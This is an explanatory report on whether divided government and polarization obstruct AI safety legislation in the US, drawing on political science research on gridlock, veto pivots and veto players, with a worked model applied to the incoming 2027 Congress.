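# Divided Government and Polarization as Obstacles to AI Safety Legislation

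## What the claim says and the terms it uses

Government is divided when different parties control the executive and at least one chamber of the legislature. It is unified when one party controls the executive and every chamber, which in a US state is also called a trifecta. Divided government is a common explanation for why legislatures fail to act. People usually cite it together with the number of stages at which opponents can stop a bill and with polarization, meaning growing distance between the parties and growing agreement within each. Many people now use these explanations for the shortage of AI safety laws.

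Recent American politics does not fit that explanation neatly. In January 2027 a Congress that Democrats won in the midterm elections will begin work under a Republican president, Donald Trump, which NPR's *Democrats win full control of Congress* (2026) described as a new era of divided government. In the two years before that, Republicans held the White House, the House of Representatives and the Senate. They went into the election without having enacted an AI safety law, so split control did not prevent one in that period, at least not directly. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported in September that neither party had coalesced around a plan and that no bill seemed to have a critical mass of support.

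Forecasts for the next two years conflict. Seven weeks before the election, Basu (2026), in *Washington's AI paralysis*, judged that the gap between Trump and the Democrats made consensus on federal AI rules unlikely until early 2029, whoever won Congress. This forecast is based on polarization and the president's veto. The day after the vote, Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, predicted that a strong law would pass within months, because large Democratic majorities have less need to compromise and Republicans have less reason to follow Trump after their defeat.

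### How a bill becomes law

A bill in Congress starts in one chamber, where it normally goes to a committee with authority over its subject. Committees receive far more bills than they can work on, and the chair, who always belongs to the majority party, picks the few that get attention. If the committee wants to recommend a bill, it holds a markup, a meeting where members vote on amendments and then on whether to send the bill to the full chamber.

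The House and Senate differ sharply in how they handle bills on the floor. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress* (2025), majority leaders in the House generally decide what reaches the floor, and a simple majority can then move legislation fairly quickly. Most House bills take an even faster route, which limits debate to 40 minutes and requires two-thirds of those voting. In the Senate, no rule lets a simple majority end debate on most questions, so senators can filibuster, or hold up a bill by extending debate. Ending a filibuster usually takes three-fifths of the Senate, or 60 votes. Senate majority leaders therefore typically have to negotiate with the minority, even when their party also holds the House and the presidency.

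Both chambers must then agree on identical text. The president has ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign the bill or veto it, and Congress can override a veto only with a two-thirds vote in each chamber. Successful overrides are rare, so a president's objections tend to shape a bill long before it reaches the president's desk. *How laws are made*, a government guide, explains that a bill also dies if the president leaves it unsigned after Congress has gone out of session. This is called a pocket veto, and Congress cannot override it. Each stage at which a bill can stop is a veto point. Sponsors sometimes get past several at once by attaching their text to a must-pass bill, one that Congress cannot easily let fail, such as the annual defense bill.

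State bills follow much the same path as federal ones, with a governor in the president's place. Every state except Nebraska has two chambers. Override rules vary, and NCSL's *At least half of legislatures set to have veto proof majorities* says they range from a simple majority of each chamber to two-thirds of its elected members. Ballotpedia's *Veto overrides in state legislatures* counts 36 states that require two-thirds of both chambers and seven that require three-fifths. Under divided government, the override threshold can determine whether the governor can block a bill. After the 2024 elections, Kansas and Kentucky both had Democratic governors, but their Republican majorities were large enough to override a veto if they stayed united.

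South Korea also has a presidential system, but a bill passes through fewer stages. Voters elect the president and a single-chamber National Assembly separately, so the two can belong to rival parties. The president can send a bill back, but the Assembly can still enact it if two-thirds of the members voting support it.

In a parliamentary system, the government needs the support of the lower house to stay in office, so it rarely has the kind of long standoff with that house that Americans are used to. Disagreements arise instead between the parties of a governing coalition, or between the government and an upper house that its opponents control, as happens in Japan and Australia.

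### Which bills count as AI safety bills

In this report, an AI safety bill is one that requires developers of the most capable AI models to assess, report or limit severe risks. Any other AI bill is a general AI bill, such as one on discrimination, deepfakes, chatbots for children or the government's own use of AI.

Illinois has passed both an AI safety bill and a general AI bill. The safety bill, SB 315 (2026), tracks the laws that California and New York adopted in 2025, according to *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026), by the startup advocacy group Engine. Those laws require developers of frontier models, the most advanced systems, to adopt safety frameworks, assess critical risks and report serious incidents to regulators. Illinois adds a yearly outside audit, according to Brennen's *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (2026). These laws focus on very large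 harms. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) compared the California and New York bills before their enactment, and found that developers would have had to report events such as outsiders gaining access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) and incidents causing more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The general bill, HB 1806 (2025), bars licensed therapists from using AI beyond a defined supporting role, whether the software is a frontier model or a simple chatbot.

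Connecticut's law falls just outside the definition because it protects whistleblowers at frontier developers but does not require those companies to assess risks, report incidents or undergo audits. Colorado's 2024 AI Act falls well outside it. The Act covers "high-risk" systems, but there the term means software that helps make important decisions about individuals, such as in hiring.

Most published counts of "AI bills" mix the two kinds, and the choice of count can change almost any finding about success rates. Brennen's center at New York University counted 159 state AI laws enacted in 2025. *The State of State AI* (Gluck, Do and Rice, 2025) included only measures likely to affect private companies and found 210 bills, while other trackers had more than 1,000. By October, governors had signed eleven of the bills that bore directly on industry, and nine more awaited a decision. Only two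 of the year's laws, California's and New York's, were AI safety laws in the sense used here. In Gluck and colleagues' breakdown by subject, "AI safety" made up 5.4 percent and "frontier/foundation" models 2.9 percent. The Consumer Federation of America (2025) took a similar view, citing Dean Ball, then a White House technology official, who said that only a few dozen of the 1,000 or so state bills were substantive regulation.

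The number of AI laws can therefore rise while AI safety legislation barely advances. By 1 July 2026, states had enacted 109 AI laws that year, but only one frontier safety bill, Illinois's, had passed a legislature.

### Stalled, vetoed, diluted

A bill stalls when it stops moving without anyone voting it down. In September 2026, Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that negotiations between the Republican Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar had stalled. It was unclear whether the senators would introduce a joint bill before the election. Committees receive so many bills that stalling is normal, so a stalled AI safety bill is weak evidence about anything until one knows how often comparable bills stall.

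A veto is easier to observe, as when Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed SB 1047 in 2024. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes the bill as placing obligations on developers, suppliers of computing power and auditors. The bill also required a "kill switch" for shutting a model down. Two AI bills that Newsom has since signed do not require one, according to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*.

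Dilution means removing or weakening a bill's duties, scope or penalties to get it passed or signed. New York's RAISE Act became law only after amendments that brought it close to California's SB 53. Dilution is usually measured against the text as introduced, which is an imperfect baseline because sponsors may ask for more than they expect to get and some amendments fix drafting mistakes. A bill can also be diluted and still fail. Connecticut's SB 2, a general AI bill, began in 2025 as a broad set of rules for high-risk systems, passed the state Senate in a much reduced form centered on transparency, and then failed to become law.

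### The claim as an argument

The usual explanation for all this can be written as three premises and a conclusion.

1. Split party control adds actors who must agree before a bill becomes law.
2. Polarization shrinks the range of bills that all of those actors would accept.
3. AI safety bills are subject to both pressures.

Conclusion: under divided and polarized government fewer AI safety bills pass, and those that do pass are weaker.

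The conclusion is that bills do worse under divided government than they would have done otherwise, so failures under divided government can establish it only if bills do better under unified government. It also combines two claims, that fewer bills pass and that those that pass are weaker. The second could be true without the first, since a divided government might pass just as many bills in weaker versions.

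All three premises are open to dispute. An additional actor matters only if it would reject something the others already accept and has the power to make that rejection final, which the governors of Kansas and Kentucky mostly lack. On polarization, *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) reports surveys from 2022 and 2023 in which Republicans supported regulation, including AI safety policies, less than Democrats did, though the two groups' views of the technology's effects were more similar. That pattern fits the claim well, since parties can agree that a danger exists and still agree on few remedies. But local officials do not vote on federal bills, and the surveys are old by the standards of AI.

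A further question is whether AI safety has become a party issue at all. *How new issues become polarized*, a study of state legislators and of debates in three states, starts from the observation that early AI policymaking in the US looked bipartisan. The main federal proposals of 2026 also had sponsors from both parties. Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan wrote a House bill that would make large developers publish safety frameworks and would preempt, or displace, state laws on AI development for three years. In the Senate, Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal sponsored a federal testing program. But two sponsors are far short of 60 votes, and legislators give up little by adding their names to a bill.

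Divided government may also affect legislation before it begins. *The bull and bear cases for AI framework* (2026), which Rep. Ted Lieu's office posted in March, argued that Democrats could wait a year and bargain from a stronger position if they expected to win at least the House. Lieu, a member of the House Democratic leadership, thought they should. The same reasoning gave Republicans a motive to offer concessions early. Some of the inaction in 2026 may therefore have come from the prospect of divided government, which complicates simple comparisons between unified and divided years.

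### Rival explanations

Several other accounts fit many of the same failures, and most of them predict trouble under unified government too.

Parties may be divided internally. Duball (2026), in *Congressional stalemates take wind out of US digital policy sails*, described disputes "across the aisle and within caucuses" as Congress ran short of time. Axios' *White House AI rollout exposes widening rift* (2026) reported that Republican members disagreed publicly over AI's effects on voters and children. Democrats were split over whether to halt advanced AI development, and some disliked the preemption in Trahan's bill, though the party's House leader cited her work as an example to follow.

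Industry opposition is another possible explanation. Companies and free-market groups fought broad state laws such as Colorado's, warning that they would stifle innovation, and the industry finances political action committees. If lobbying is the cause, bills should get weaker wherever the affected firms are strong, whichever party governs. But the industry is divided. By September 2026 the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google were calling for a slower pace of development. Trump's allies among venture capitalists suspected them of seeking rules that would lock in their lead, and Engine worried that startups would bear the cost of standards written for the largest developers.

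Safety bills may stall because voters don't care enough about them. Hashim thinks the 2026 election will matter a great deal for AI, but that AI did not decide many people's votes outside some local races and ballot measures. A legislator who lets a safety bill die faces no consequences if few voters notice. If this explanation is right, bills will move after a frightening event or a surge in public concern, even without a change in party control.

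A governor's own preferences can also decide whether a bill becomes law. Newsom, a Democrat, vetoed SB 1047 after a Democratic legislature passed it, so party control cannot explain the veto. But a veto is easy to attribute to the governor's preferences after the fact, so this explanation is useful only when the governor's stated reasons or conduct on similar bills support it.

Finally, legislators may not know what to require. House Speaker Mike Johnson said in September 2026 that he would recall the House to vote on AI regulation "if we had the solution", and warned against rushing into rules that Congress did not yet understand. This argument can be sincere, or it can be a convenient way for an opponent of regulation to say no. Gluck and colleagues also list uncertainty over definitions as a persistent problem for state lawmakers. Where uncertainty is the real obstacle, members of both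 parties are likely to hesitate, and to agree more easily on reporting and testing than on firm limits.

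## Divided government and the number of laws passed

Political scientists have spent more than thirty years measuring whether divided governments pass fewer laws, and most of that work responds to David Mayhew's *Divided We Govern* (1991). Before it appeared, scholars generally thought that parties held together the institutions the Constitution separates. They expected a president to get things done if his party also ran Congress and to face deadlock if it didn't. The political scientist James MacGregor Burns, who shared this view, complained in 1963 of a system "designed for deadlock and inaction".

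### Mayhew's list

David Mayhew of Yale University tested this belief in *Divided We Govern* (1991) by listing the important laws that Congress passed from 1947 to 1990, meaning those that were both innovative and consequential. His first search, Sweep One, used end-of-session review articles in the New York Times and the Washington Post to find laws that informed observers thought important at the time. Sweep Two used later books and articles by policy specialists, which also identified laws whose importance took years to show. He left out routine spending bills and defense policy.

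Unified governments averaged 12.8 important laws per two-year Congress, and divided governments averaged 11.7. This gap of about one law was much smaller than the older view implied, and some individual Congresses contradicted that view. The Congress of 1965–66, in which Lyndon Johnson had large Democratic majorities, passed 22 important laws. So did the Congresses of 1969–70 and 1973–74, when Democrats controlled both chambers and a Republican was president. One of Mayhew's explanations was that members of Congress who want reelection or higher office benefit from passing laws whichever party is in charge. He has since continued the list, and his *List of important enactments, 2017-2018* extends it into Trump's first term.

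A count of laws doesn't show how long a law took to pass or how much its sponsors conceded. Edwards, Barrett and Peake (1997), in *The Legislative Impact of Divided Government*, relay a similar objection from the political scientist James Sundquist. He asked whether the Clean Air Act of 1990 should count as a success, given that it followed a 13-year impasse, most of it under divided government. A list like Mayhew's counts it the same as any other law. The objection matters here because the claim about AI safety bills is partly about dilution, and most of the research that followed Mayhew kept counting laws.

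### Which laws to count

Sean Kelly published one of the first replies to Mayhew in 1993. He kept only the laws that appeared in both of Mayhew's sweeps, reasoning that a truly innovative law should look important both at the time and later. On this shorter list, unified governments passed clearly more laws than divided ones. The stricter rule, however, drops laws such as the Gun Control Act of 1968, which historians rank as major but year-end newspaper reviewers did not. Mayhew replied in "Let's Stick with the Larger List".

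Howell, Adler and colleagues (2000), in *Divided Government and the Legislative Productivity of Congress, 1945-94*, found a statistical reason for the disagreement. The number of important laws per Congress rose steeply into the early 1970s and then fell, and a simple comparison of averages mixes that trend with the effect of party control. After removing the trend and analyzing the two sweeps separately, they found that unified governments produced about three more Sweep One laws per Congress than divided governments did, but about two fewer of the laws that only Sweep Two had picked up. Mayhew had added the two groups together, so the opposite effects largely canceled out.

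Howell and colleagues trusted the first result more. None of the policy histories behind Sweep Two dated from before 1968, and historians writing in the 1970s and 1980s naturally focused on recent laws, from years when divided government was common. The Sweep Two pattern also depended heavily on two very productive Congresses under Nixon. These are reasonable grounds for preferring judgments made when the laws passed, but the first result rests on what two newspapers considered important.

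They then sorted all 17,663 public laws enacted from 1945 to 1994 into four tiers, using the newspapers, Mayhew's first sweep and the *CQ Almanac*, a yearly record of what Congress did.

| Tier | How a law qualified | Laws, 1945–94 | Effect of divided government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landmark | Mayhew's Sweep One | 226 | About 30 percent fewer |
| Major | A mention in either newspaper's review and at least six pages in the *Almanac* | 292 | No clear difference |
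| Ordinary | A place in the *Almanac*'s summary | 1,770 | No clear difference |
| Minor | Everything else, including commemorative laws | 15,375 | About 97 more per Congress |

Divided government reduces the number of landmark laws, a small group of about nine per Congress, while increasing the number of trivial ones. Even for landmark laws, the long-term trend had a larger effect than party control. Howell and colleagues estimate that this trend raised the number of landmark laws per Congress by about 7.5 between the 1940s and the early 1970s, twice their largest estimate of the effect of divided government.

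Later and broader studies also find that unified governments pass more important laws. *Unified Government, Divided Government, and Party Responsiveness* (Coleman 1999) tried several measures of important legislation since the Second World War and found unified government significantly more productive. *Divided Government and Significant Legislation* (Ansolabehere, Palmer and Schneer 2017) went back to the first Congress in 1789. It found that unified control is associated with one additional significant act per Congress in the nineteenth century and four in the twentieth, though party control does not explain the broad rises and falls in output. These findings weaken Mayhew's conclusion that party control makes no difference, but his evidence that divided governments pass plenty of important laws still stands.

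### Counting the failures

A list of enacted laws leaves out whatever Congress tried to do and could not. Sarah Binder, a political scientist at George Washington University and the Brookings Institution, dealt with this by measuring failure against the size of the agenda. She used the unsigned editorials of the New York Times to work out which issues were on the national agenda during each Congress, and then checked which of them Congress had acted on. Her gridlock score is a simple fraction:

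gridlock score = agenda issues left without a law ÷ all agenda issues

Two real Congresses show why the choice of measure matters. Mayhew's list gives 16 important laws for 1967–68, when Johnson had a Democratic Congress, and 22 for 1973–74, when Republican presidents faced one. Judged by the count, the divided government did better. But Edwards and colleagues also recorded important bills that failed after the president had taken a position on them, and found 13 in 1967–68 and 32 in 1973–74. The failure rate was therefore 13 out of 29, or 45 percent, under unified government and 32 out of 54, or 59 percent, under divided government. The Congress of 1973–74 passed more laws and also left more undone, because it attempted much more. (Binder's own scores use a different agenda, so they would not match these figures.)

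Binder concluded that divided government makes gridlock worse. She also found that disagreement between the House and the Senate mattered a great deal, and called the two-chamber structure "perhaps the most critical structural factor". Her method has a limitation when applied to a subject like AI safety, because it counts an issue as part of the agenda only if a newspaper's editorial board has written about it. A technical question that draws no editorials can sit in committee for years without being counted as a failure.

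### Bills the president opposes

The study by Edwards and colleagues is the most informative about when party control matters. They started with more than 2,000 bills that failed between 1947 and 1992 and kept those that Congress had seriously considered, usually by holding hearings, and that would have been important if enacted. That left 638 bills, and the president had taken a position on 519 of them. They separated the bills that presidents opposed from those that presidents supported.

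Bills the president supported failed at about the same rate under divided government (52 percent) as under unified government (54 percent). Presidents blocked more than nine in ten of the bills they opposed under either arrangement, but they opposed far more bills under divided government. They opposed 37 percent of potentially important legislation in divided Congresses and only 12 percent under unified government, since a president's own party rarely sends up bills that the president dislikes. In a regression, divided government added 6.7 failures per Congress among bills the president opposed and had no significant effect on the others.

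Across all the bills, the odds of failure rose from 1.7 to 1 under unified government to about 2.5 to 1 under divided government. Edwards and colleagues concluded that divided government constrains only legislation that the administration opposes.

Two features of the design limit the conclusions one can draw. First, they treated a president as supporting any law that the president signed. A bill that the White House had bargained down to a much weaker version therefore counts as one that the president supported and Congress passed, so the comparison does not measure how much bills were weakened, as they acknowledged. Second, all but one of their periods of divided government paired a Republican president with a Democratic Congress. They suspected that Democratic majorities who wanted to legislate might accept a Republican president's version of a bill to get something done, and that Democratic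 presidents facing conservative Republican majorities might produce gridlock "in its most stark form".

### How often majority parties get their way

More recently, researchers have studied whether a party that controls a chamber of Congress can pass what it promised. In *Non-Party Government* (2019), Curry and Lee identified 254 priorities of the majority parties in Congress from 1985 to 2016. They used the leaders' opening speeches and the bill numbers that each chamber reserves for its leaders, and filled in details from press coverage. The majority got nothing on 124 of these priorities, or 49 percent, and got most of what it wanted on 50.

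The remaining 80 priorities ended in a law that fell short of the party's goals or required substantial compromise. They make up about 62 percent of the 130 priorities that led to any law, which were among the bills party leaders cared about most. These figures are the closest thing in this literature to a measure of dilution. An AI safety bill that passes in a weaker form than its sponsors wanted would be a normal outcome, whatever the cause.

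In *The Limits of Party* (2020), Curry and Lee further argue against the belief that Congress has turned into partisan trench warfare. In the Niskanen Center's *Unified or Divided Government*, they reported that parties failed outright on 43 percent of their priorities under unified government and 49 percent under divided government, based on 265 priorities through 2018. The six-point difference is modest, and even a party holding the House, the Senate and the presidency can still expect to get nothing on more than two-fifths of its top goals.

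They also found that new laws usually have support from both parties. In every Congress since the early 1970s, more than 71 percent of the House minority on average voted for the bills that became law, and for landmark laws the figure was 66 percent. The House minority party's support for landmark laws fell below half in only two Congresses, 1993–94 and 2009–10, when Democrats had unified control. These figures leave out bills that the minority blocked. They show that a bill normally needs votes from both parties to pass, not that the parties agree on much.

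That distinction helps reconcile Curry and Lee with Binder, who sees more stalemate as the parties move apart. Congress can settle a smaller share of the issues before it and still do so with votes from both parties. Curry and Lee's own figures show majority parties failing more often over time, with the worst results in the 2010s.

The four majorities they single out for getting nothing on the vast majority of their priorities served in 1999–2000, 2011–12, 2013–14 and 2015–16. Each time, a Democratic president faced Republicans in control of at least one chamber, the situation Edwards and colleagues thought might produce the starkest gridlock. The average gap of six points may therefore understate the effect in polarized times, or at least when a Democratic president faces a Republican chamber. The evidence is thin, and the Republican majority of 1995–96 is a counterexample, since it failed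 on relatively few of its priorities under Bill Clinton. From January 2027 the parties will be the other way round. Historically, a Republican president and a Democratic Congress have been the more productive combination, although most of the evidence comes from before the parties grew so far apart.

In *Minority Party Capacity in Congress*, Ballard and Curry use every bill that the House considered from 1985 to 2006 to argue that a minority party can shape laws when the majority faces constraints, the minority is united on the issue, and the minority would rather legislate than campaign. House Democrats in 2026 were split over AI, so they did not obviously meet the unity condition, and Lieu's advice to wait a year suggests that their preference for legislating was also in doubt.

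### Evidence from the states

At the federal level, researchers have only one legislature to study, and its party control changes every few years at most. The fifty states offer far more variation, and studies of them have produced less uniform results than studies of Congress.

*Divided We Reform*, a paper from the research network CESifo, finds that US states between 1978 and 2010 were around 25 percent more likely to adopt a welfare reform under divided government than under unified government. States with divided governments may differ from other states in ways that also affect welfare policy, so the paper looks at close elections, where the winning party, and therefore the form of government, is nearly random. The result held in those cases. One possible reason is that two parties sharing power compete for credit on an issue voters care about, while a party in sole control can put off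 a difficult reform without anyone else taking it up.

State budgets fit the traditional view better. In the Niskanen Center interview *Are Divided Governments the Cause of Delays and Shutdowns*, the researcher Kirkland gave some support to the idea that divided government delays budgets, though some states are late year after year and others finish on time. Unlike most bills, a budget must eventually pass, so conflict leads to delay.

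*Governing through Gridlock* compares the bills introduced in a cross-section of states over 117 years and reports that legislators turn to less contentious topics under divided government. Counts of failed bills therefore miss some of the effect of divided government, because legislators who expect a bill to fail may not write it. The number of bills introduced could stay level, and the share that pass could even rise, while fewer of them are contentious. This suggests checking what kinds of AI bills a divided legislature takes up, since the parties may well find it easier to agree on a rule about deepfakes in elections than on mandatory outside audits of AI developers.

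### From averages to one AI bill

How far these findings apply to AI safety depends first on how ambitious the bill is. Howell and colleagues found a clear drop under divided government only in landmark laws. A federal law modeled on California's SB 53 might well fall in their major or ordinary tier, where party control had no detectable effect. A law requiring a license to train the most capable models would look more like a landmark. The claim that divided government blocks AI safety bills is thus more plausible for strong bills than for modest ones, and sponsors under divided government have a reason to scale back strong bills. These studies also count whole laws, so a duty on AI developers inside the annual defense bill would mostly go uncounted.

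Even where the average effect is real, it does little to explain why a particular bill died. In the model of Edwards and colleagues, the odds of failure are 1.7 to 1 under unified government and 2.5 to 1 under divided government, or chances of about 63 and 71 percent. Bills are more likely to fail than not in both cases, and only about 1.13 times as likely to fail when government is divided. The failure of one AI safety bill under divided government is therefore almost no evidence that divided government was the reason. These odds apply only to bills that got serious consideration and a position from the president. Most AI safety bills in Congress have not come that far, and their chances of passing are worse under either arrangement.

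The president's position on a bill matters more than which party controls Congress. If Trump supports an AI bill in 2027, the postwar record suggests that Democratic control of Congress will not by itself make the bill much more likely to fail. If he opposes one, its chances look poor, since Congress overrode presidents on only 12 important bills in the 46 years that Edwards and colleagues covered. That record is the strongest support in the literature for Basu's forecast that federal AI rules will have to wait until 2029. Hashim's prediction of a strong law within months can come true only if Trump signs the bill or enough Republicans defect to override him, and larger Democratic majorities would help only with the override.

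The same findings suggest a different reading of 2025 and 2026. A president's party seldom pushes bills that the president dislikes, so under unified government such bills tend to die too early to count as serious failures. Democratic committee chairs will have no such reason to hold back. More AI safety bills will probably get hearings and votes in 2027, and more of them will then fail publicly. An observer who compared the two Congresses by the number of prominent failures could wrongly conclude that divided government had made things worse, when the increase came from more bills advancing that far.

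Averages over all laws include many subjects on which the parties settled their positions long ago, such as taxes, labor and social insurance. AI safety is newer and much more technical, and the lobbyists most interested in it disagree with one another. The welfare study shows that divided government can affect a single issue in the opposite direction from the federal average, so the average is a poor guide to its effect on AI legislation. Mayhew's explanation for productive divided governments may also not apply to AI safety. It relies on legislators who expect voters to reward them for passing laws, and if few voters choose a candidate based on AI safety, that reward is small whichever party controls Congress.

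## Veto points and the votes a bill needs

Counts of laws show how often governments fail to legislate, but they cannot explain why one bill dies and another passes. To explain that, political scientists identify who can stop a bill and what each of them would accept. Most of the theory comes from two books. Keith Krehbiel's *Pivotal Politics* (1998) covers the US Congress, and George Tsebelis's *Veto Players* (2002) compares political systems of every kind.

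### Krehbiel's pivots

Krehbiel set out to explain why Congress often leaves a law alone when a majority of its members would like to change it, and why the bills that do pass usually have large bipartisan majorities. Curry and Lee later confirmed the second pattern. Older theories struggled to explain either one because they assumed that policy follows the median legislator, who has equal numbers of colleagues on either side. If only that person mattered, a bare majority would always be enough. McCarty's *Pivotal politics, partisan polarization, and policy predictability* adds that polarization has no effect in these theories, because it doesn't matter how far other legislators are from the middle.

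Krehbiel called his alternative "unabashedly elementary" in a chapter that Smith, Roberts and Vander Wielen (2008) reprinted. Every possible policy on a subject has a place on a single line. Each legislator has a favorite point on the line and likes policies less the further they lie from it. Congress has only one chamber, a simplification that Krehbiel defended in a later article, *Pivotal Politics* (1999), on the ground that the two real chambers often have similar preferences. Parties play no role. Magazinnik, in *Introduction to the American Political Process*, a set of MIT lecture slides, gives the order of moves:

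1. The median legislator proposes a bill or leaves current law alone.
2. The senator whose vote makes 60 decides whether to end a filibuster.
3. The president signs the bill or vetoes it.
4. After a veto, Congress can override with two-thirds of the votes.

The senator who supplies the 60th vote is the filibuster pivot, and the one who supplies the 67th is the veto pivot. Everyone in the model anticipates the later steps, so the median legislator writes a bill that will survive them. Filibusters and vetoes can therefore be rare even when the threat of them shapes every bill.

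### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, policy toward AI developers runs from 0 (no duties) to 10 (nobody may train an advanced model without a license), and current law stands at 1. The median senator wants 7 and the president wants 2. When the hundred senators are ranked from most to least in favor of regulation, the 60th wants 4 and the 67th wants 3.

Someone who wants policy *x* will accept a stronger bill until it overshoots *x* by as much as current law falls short of it. With current law at 1, that limit is:

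strongest acceptable bill = 2*x* − 1

The limit is 7 for the 60th senator, 5 for the 67th and 3 for the president. The median senator's limit lies beyond the end of the scale, so that senator prefers any stronger bill to current law. A senator or president is indifferent between current law and a bill exactly at their limit, and Krehbiel assumes they will support the bill.

The median senator would like to pass a bill at 7. The 60th senator would barely accept it, so a filibuster would fail. But the president would veto it, and the override would fail because the 67th senator prefers current law to anything above 5. The median senator therefore lowers the bill to 5. The president still vetoes it, but 67 senators vote to override, and the bill becomes law.

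A president who wants 8 will sign a bill at 7, so the 67th senator no longer matters. The 60th senator still matters but will accept 7, so the median senator gets the law he or she wanted.

In the third case, the president again wants 2, but the 67th senator moves from 3 to 1.5, which lowers that senator's limit to 2. An override can now pass a bill no higher than 2, while the president will sign one at 3. The median senator does better by satisfying the president, so the law ends up at 3.

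| President wants | 67th senator wants | Strongest bill the president signs | Strongest bill that survives a veto | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 5, by override |
| 8 | 3 | 7 | 5 | 7, signed |
| 2 | 1.5 | 3 | 2 | 3, signed |
| 1 | 1 | None | None | Current law stays at 1 |

The majority wants 7 in every row. Only one row ends with no new law, the one where both the president and the 67th senator are content with current law. In two others, the majority gets a weaker law than it wanted. The same arithmetic predicts weaker laws as well as deadlock, and a weaker law is the usual result when current law is far from what the pivots want.

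None of these steps refers to a party. The president and the median senator are the same in the first and third rows, but the law falls from 5 to 3 because the 67th senator has moved away from the median. Changing the president can matter a great deal, as the second row shows, but a more hostile president would make no difference in the first row, because Congress could still pass a law at 5 over the veto of a president who wanted 0. An election that moved the median senator from 7 to 9 would also change nothing unless it moved the 67th senator too. *Institutional and Partisan Sources of Gridlock* (Krehbiel 1996) concludes more generally that supermajority rules produce gridlock under both unified and divided government.

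### What the gridlock interval protects

The gridlock interval is the range of existing policies that no bill can change. In the first row, it starts at 3. If current law were at 3 or higher, the president and the 67th senator would both refuse to strengthen it, and the median senator would refuse to weaken it unless it were above 7. Even if it were somewhat above 7, a minority of strongly pro-regulation senators could filibuster a repeal, so the interval extends past 7.

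This means that, in the model, passing a modest AI law first makes it harder to pass a stronger one later. With current law at 1, the majority can pass a bill at 5. If Congress first passes a law at 2, the strongest bill the 67th senator will accept falls from 5 to 4, because current law has become less objectionable. If Congress first passes a law at 3, no second bill can pass. A weak first law may still be worth having, for example because it produces information that changes senators' minds.

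The interval also explains how an issue can become open to change over time. Brady and Volden's *Revolving Gridlock*, which builds on Krehbiel's work, describes how Congress left the minimum wage at $3.35 an hour through most of the 1980s. Inflation gradually eroded the wage's purchasing power until it fell outside the range that the pivots would defend. The book places the 1989 veto pivot at $4.00, which made $4.65 the highest wage that pivot would accept. Democrats opened at $4.65, President George H. W. Bush supported $4.25, and the Senate voted for $4.55. An increase became law under Bush, a Republican facing a Democratic Congress.

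Something similar could happen with AI. As models become more capable, a fixed rule may cover less of the risk, so that a law at 1 works like a law at 0. The 67th senator in the first row would then accept a bill at 6. Brady and Volden are less certain than Krehbiel about where a bill will end up. They think bargaining can put it anywhere between the pivot's favorite policy and the pivot's limit, which in the first row means between 3 and 5 if the law still works like a law at 1.

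Family leave is a case where diluting a bill did not save it. By 1992 its sponsors had exempted the best-paid tenth of a company's workforce and restricted the leave, which was unpaid, to people who had worked at least 25 hours a week for a year. "This is not a generous bill," House Speaker Tom Foley said. Thirty-seven Republicans supported it, but Bush still vetoed it. Bill Clinton signed a family leave law soon after replacing him in 1993, much as the second row of the example would suggest. Later that year, Clinton's jobs stimulus package ran into a Senate filibuster, although Democrats controlled both chambers.

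### Tsebelis's veto players

Tsebelis defines a veto player as any person or body whose agreement is necessary to change the law. The US constitution gives this role to the president, the House and the Senate. In much of Western Europe, the veto players are the parties in a governing coalition, which can block a bill just as effectively. Tsebelis therefore groups Italy with the United States as countries with many veto players, although Italy has a parliamentary system and the United States a presidential one. Britain and Greece have a single veto player and can change their laws quickly.

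Tsebelis uses the term winset for the set of policies that every veto player would accept in place of current law. In the first row of the example, the winset runs from 1 to 5. When the winset is small, large changes are impossible, which he calls policy stability. In an earlier article, Tsebelis (1995) argues that change is harder when there are more veto players, when they are further apart and when each is more united internally.

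Adding a veto player does not always change the outcome. If the example included a House whose median member wanted 5, the House would accept anything the 67th senator accepted, and the result would stay the same. The distance between players can change the outcome even when their number does not change, as the move from 3 to 1.5 shows. Unity also matters, because sponsors can win over part of a divided group but not part of a party that votes as a bloc. Republicans in Congress, for example, disagreed publicly about AI in 2026.

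Whoever writes the bill has the power to choose among the outcomes in the winset. The median senator picks 5, the end of the winset closest to 7. If someone who wanted 2 wrote the bill and could forbid amendments, the result would be 2. Tsebelis points out that this power shrinks as the winset does, since there are fewer outcomes to choose from.

He also argues that many veto players preserve whatever policy already exists, good or bad. They keep deficits high in countries used to high deficits, such as Italy, and low in countries used to low ones, such as Switzerland. By the same logic, a country with many veto players will be slow to add AI rules if it has few, and slow to relax them if they are already strict.

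### The new Congress in numbers

The Congress taking office in January 2027 will have a much larger Democratic majority than election forecasters usually expect from one midterm. ABC News' *Democrats clinch a historic House majority of at least 259 seats* (2026) put the Senate majority at 56 seats. On December 4, Commander (2026), in *Democrats flip House seat, expand largest majority in over 30 years*, counted 260 Democrats and 173 Republicans in the House. Two Louisiana seats go to runoffs on December 12, so Democrats will hold 260 to 262 House seats.

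| Step | Votes needed | Democrats | Republicans needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass a bill in the House | 218 | 260 | None |
| End a filibuster in the Senate | 60 | 56 | 4 |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 | 260 | 30 |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 56 | 11 |

The Democratic figure of 56 includes two independents. The override numbers are calculated as if every member votes. The Constitution requires two-thirds of those voting, so absences reduce the number needed. Ending a filibuster takes 60 votes however many senators are present, so absences make it harder. In September 1988 an attempt to end a filibuster on the minimum wage failed with nine senators absent.

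If every Democrat favors AI regulation more than every Republican does, the 60th most pro-regulation senator is the fourth most sympathetic Republican, and the 67th is the eleventh. In the outgoing Senate, where Democrats held 47 seats, they were the thirteenth and twentieth. The election has therefore moved both pivots toward the Democrats, perhaps by a good deal. The gain may be smaller than it appears from the seat numbers if the Republicans who lost were among the most open to regulation.

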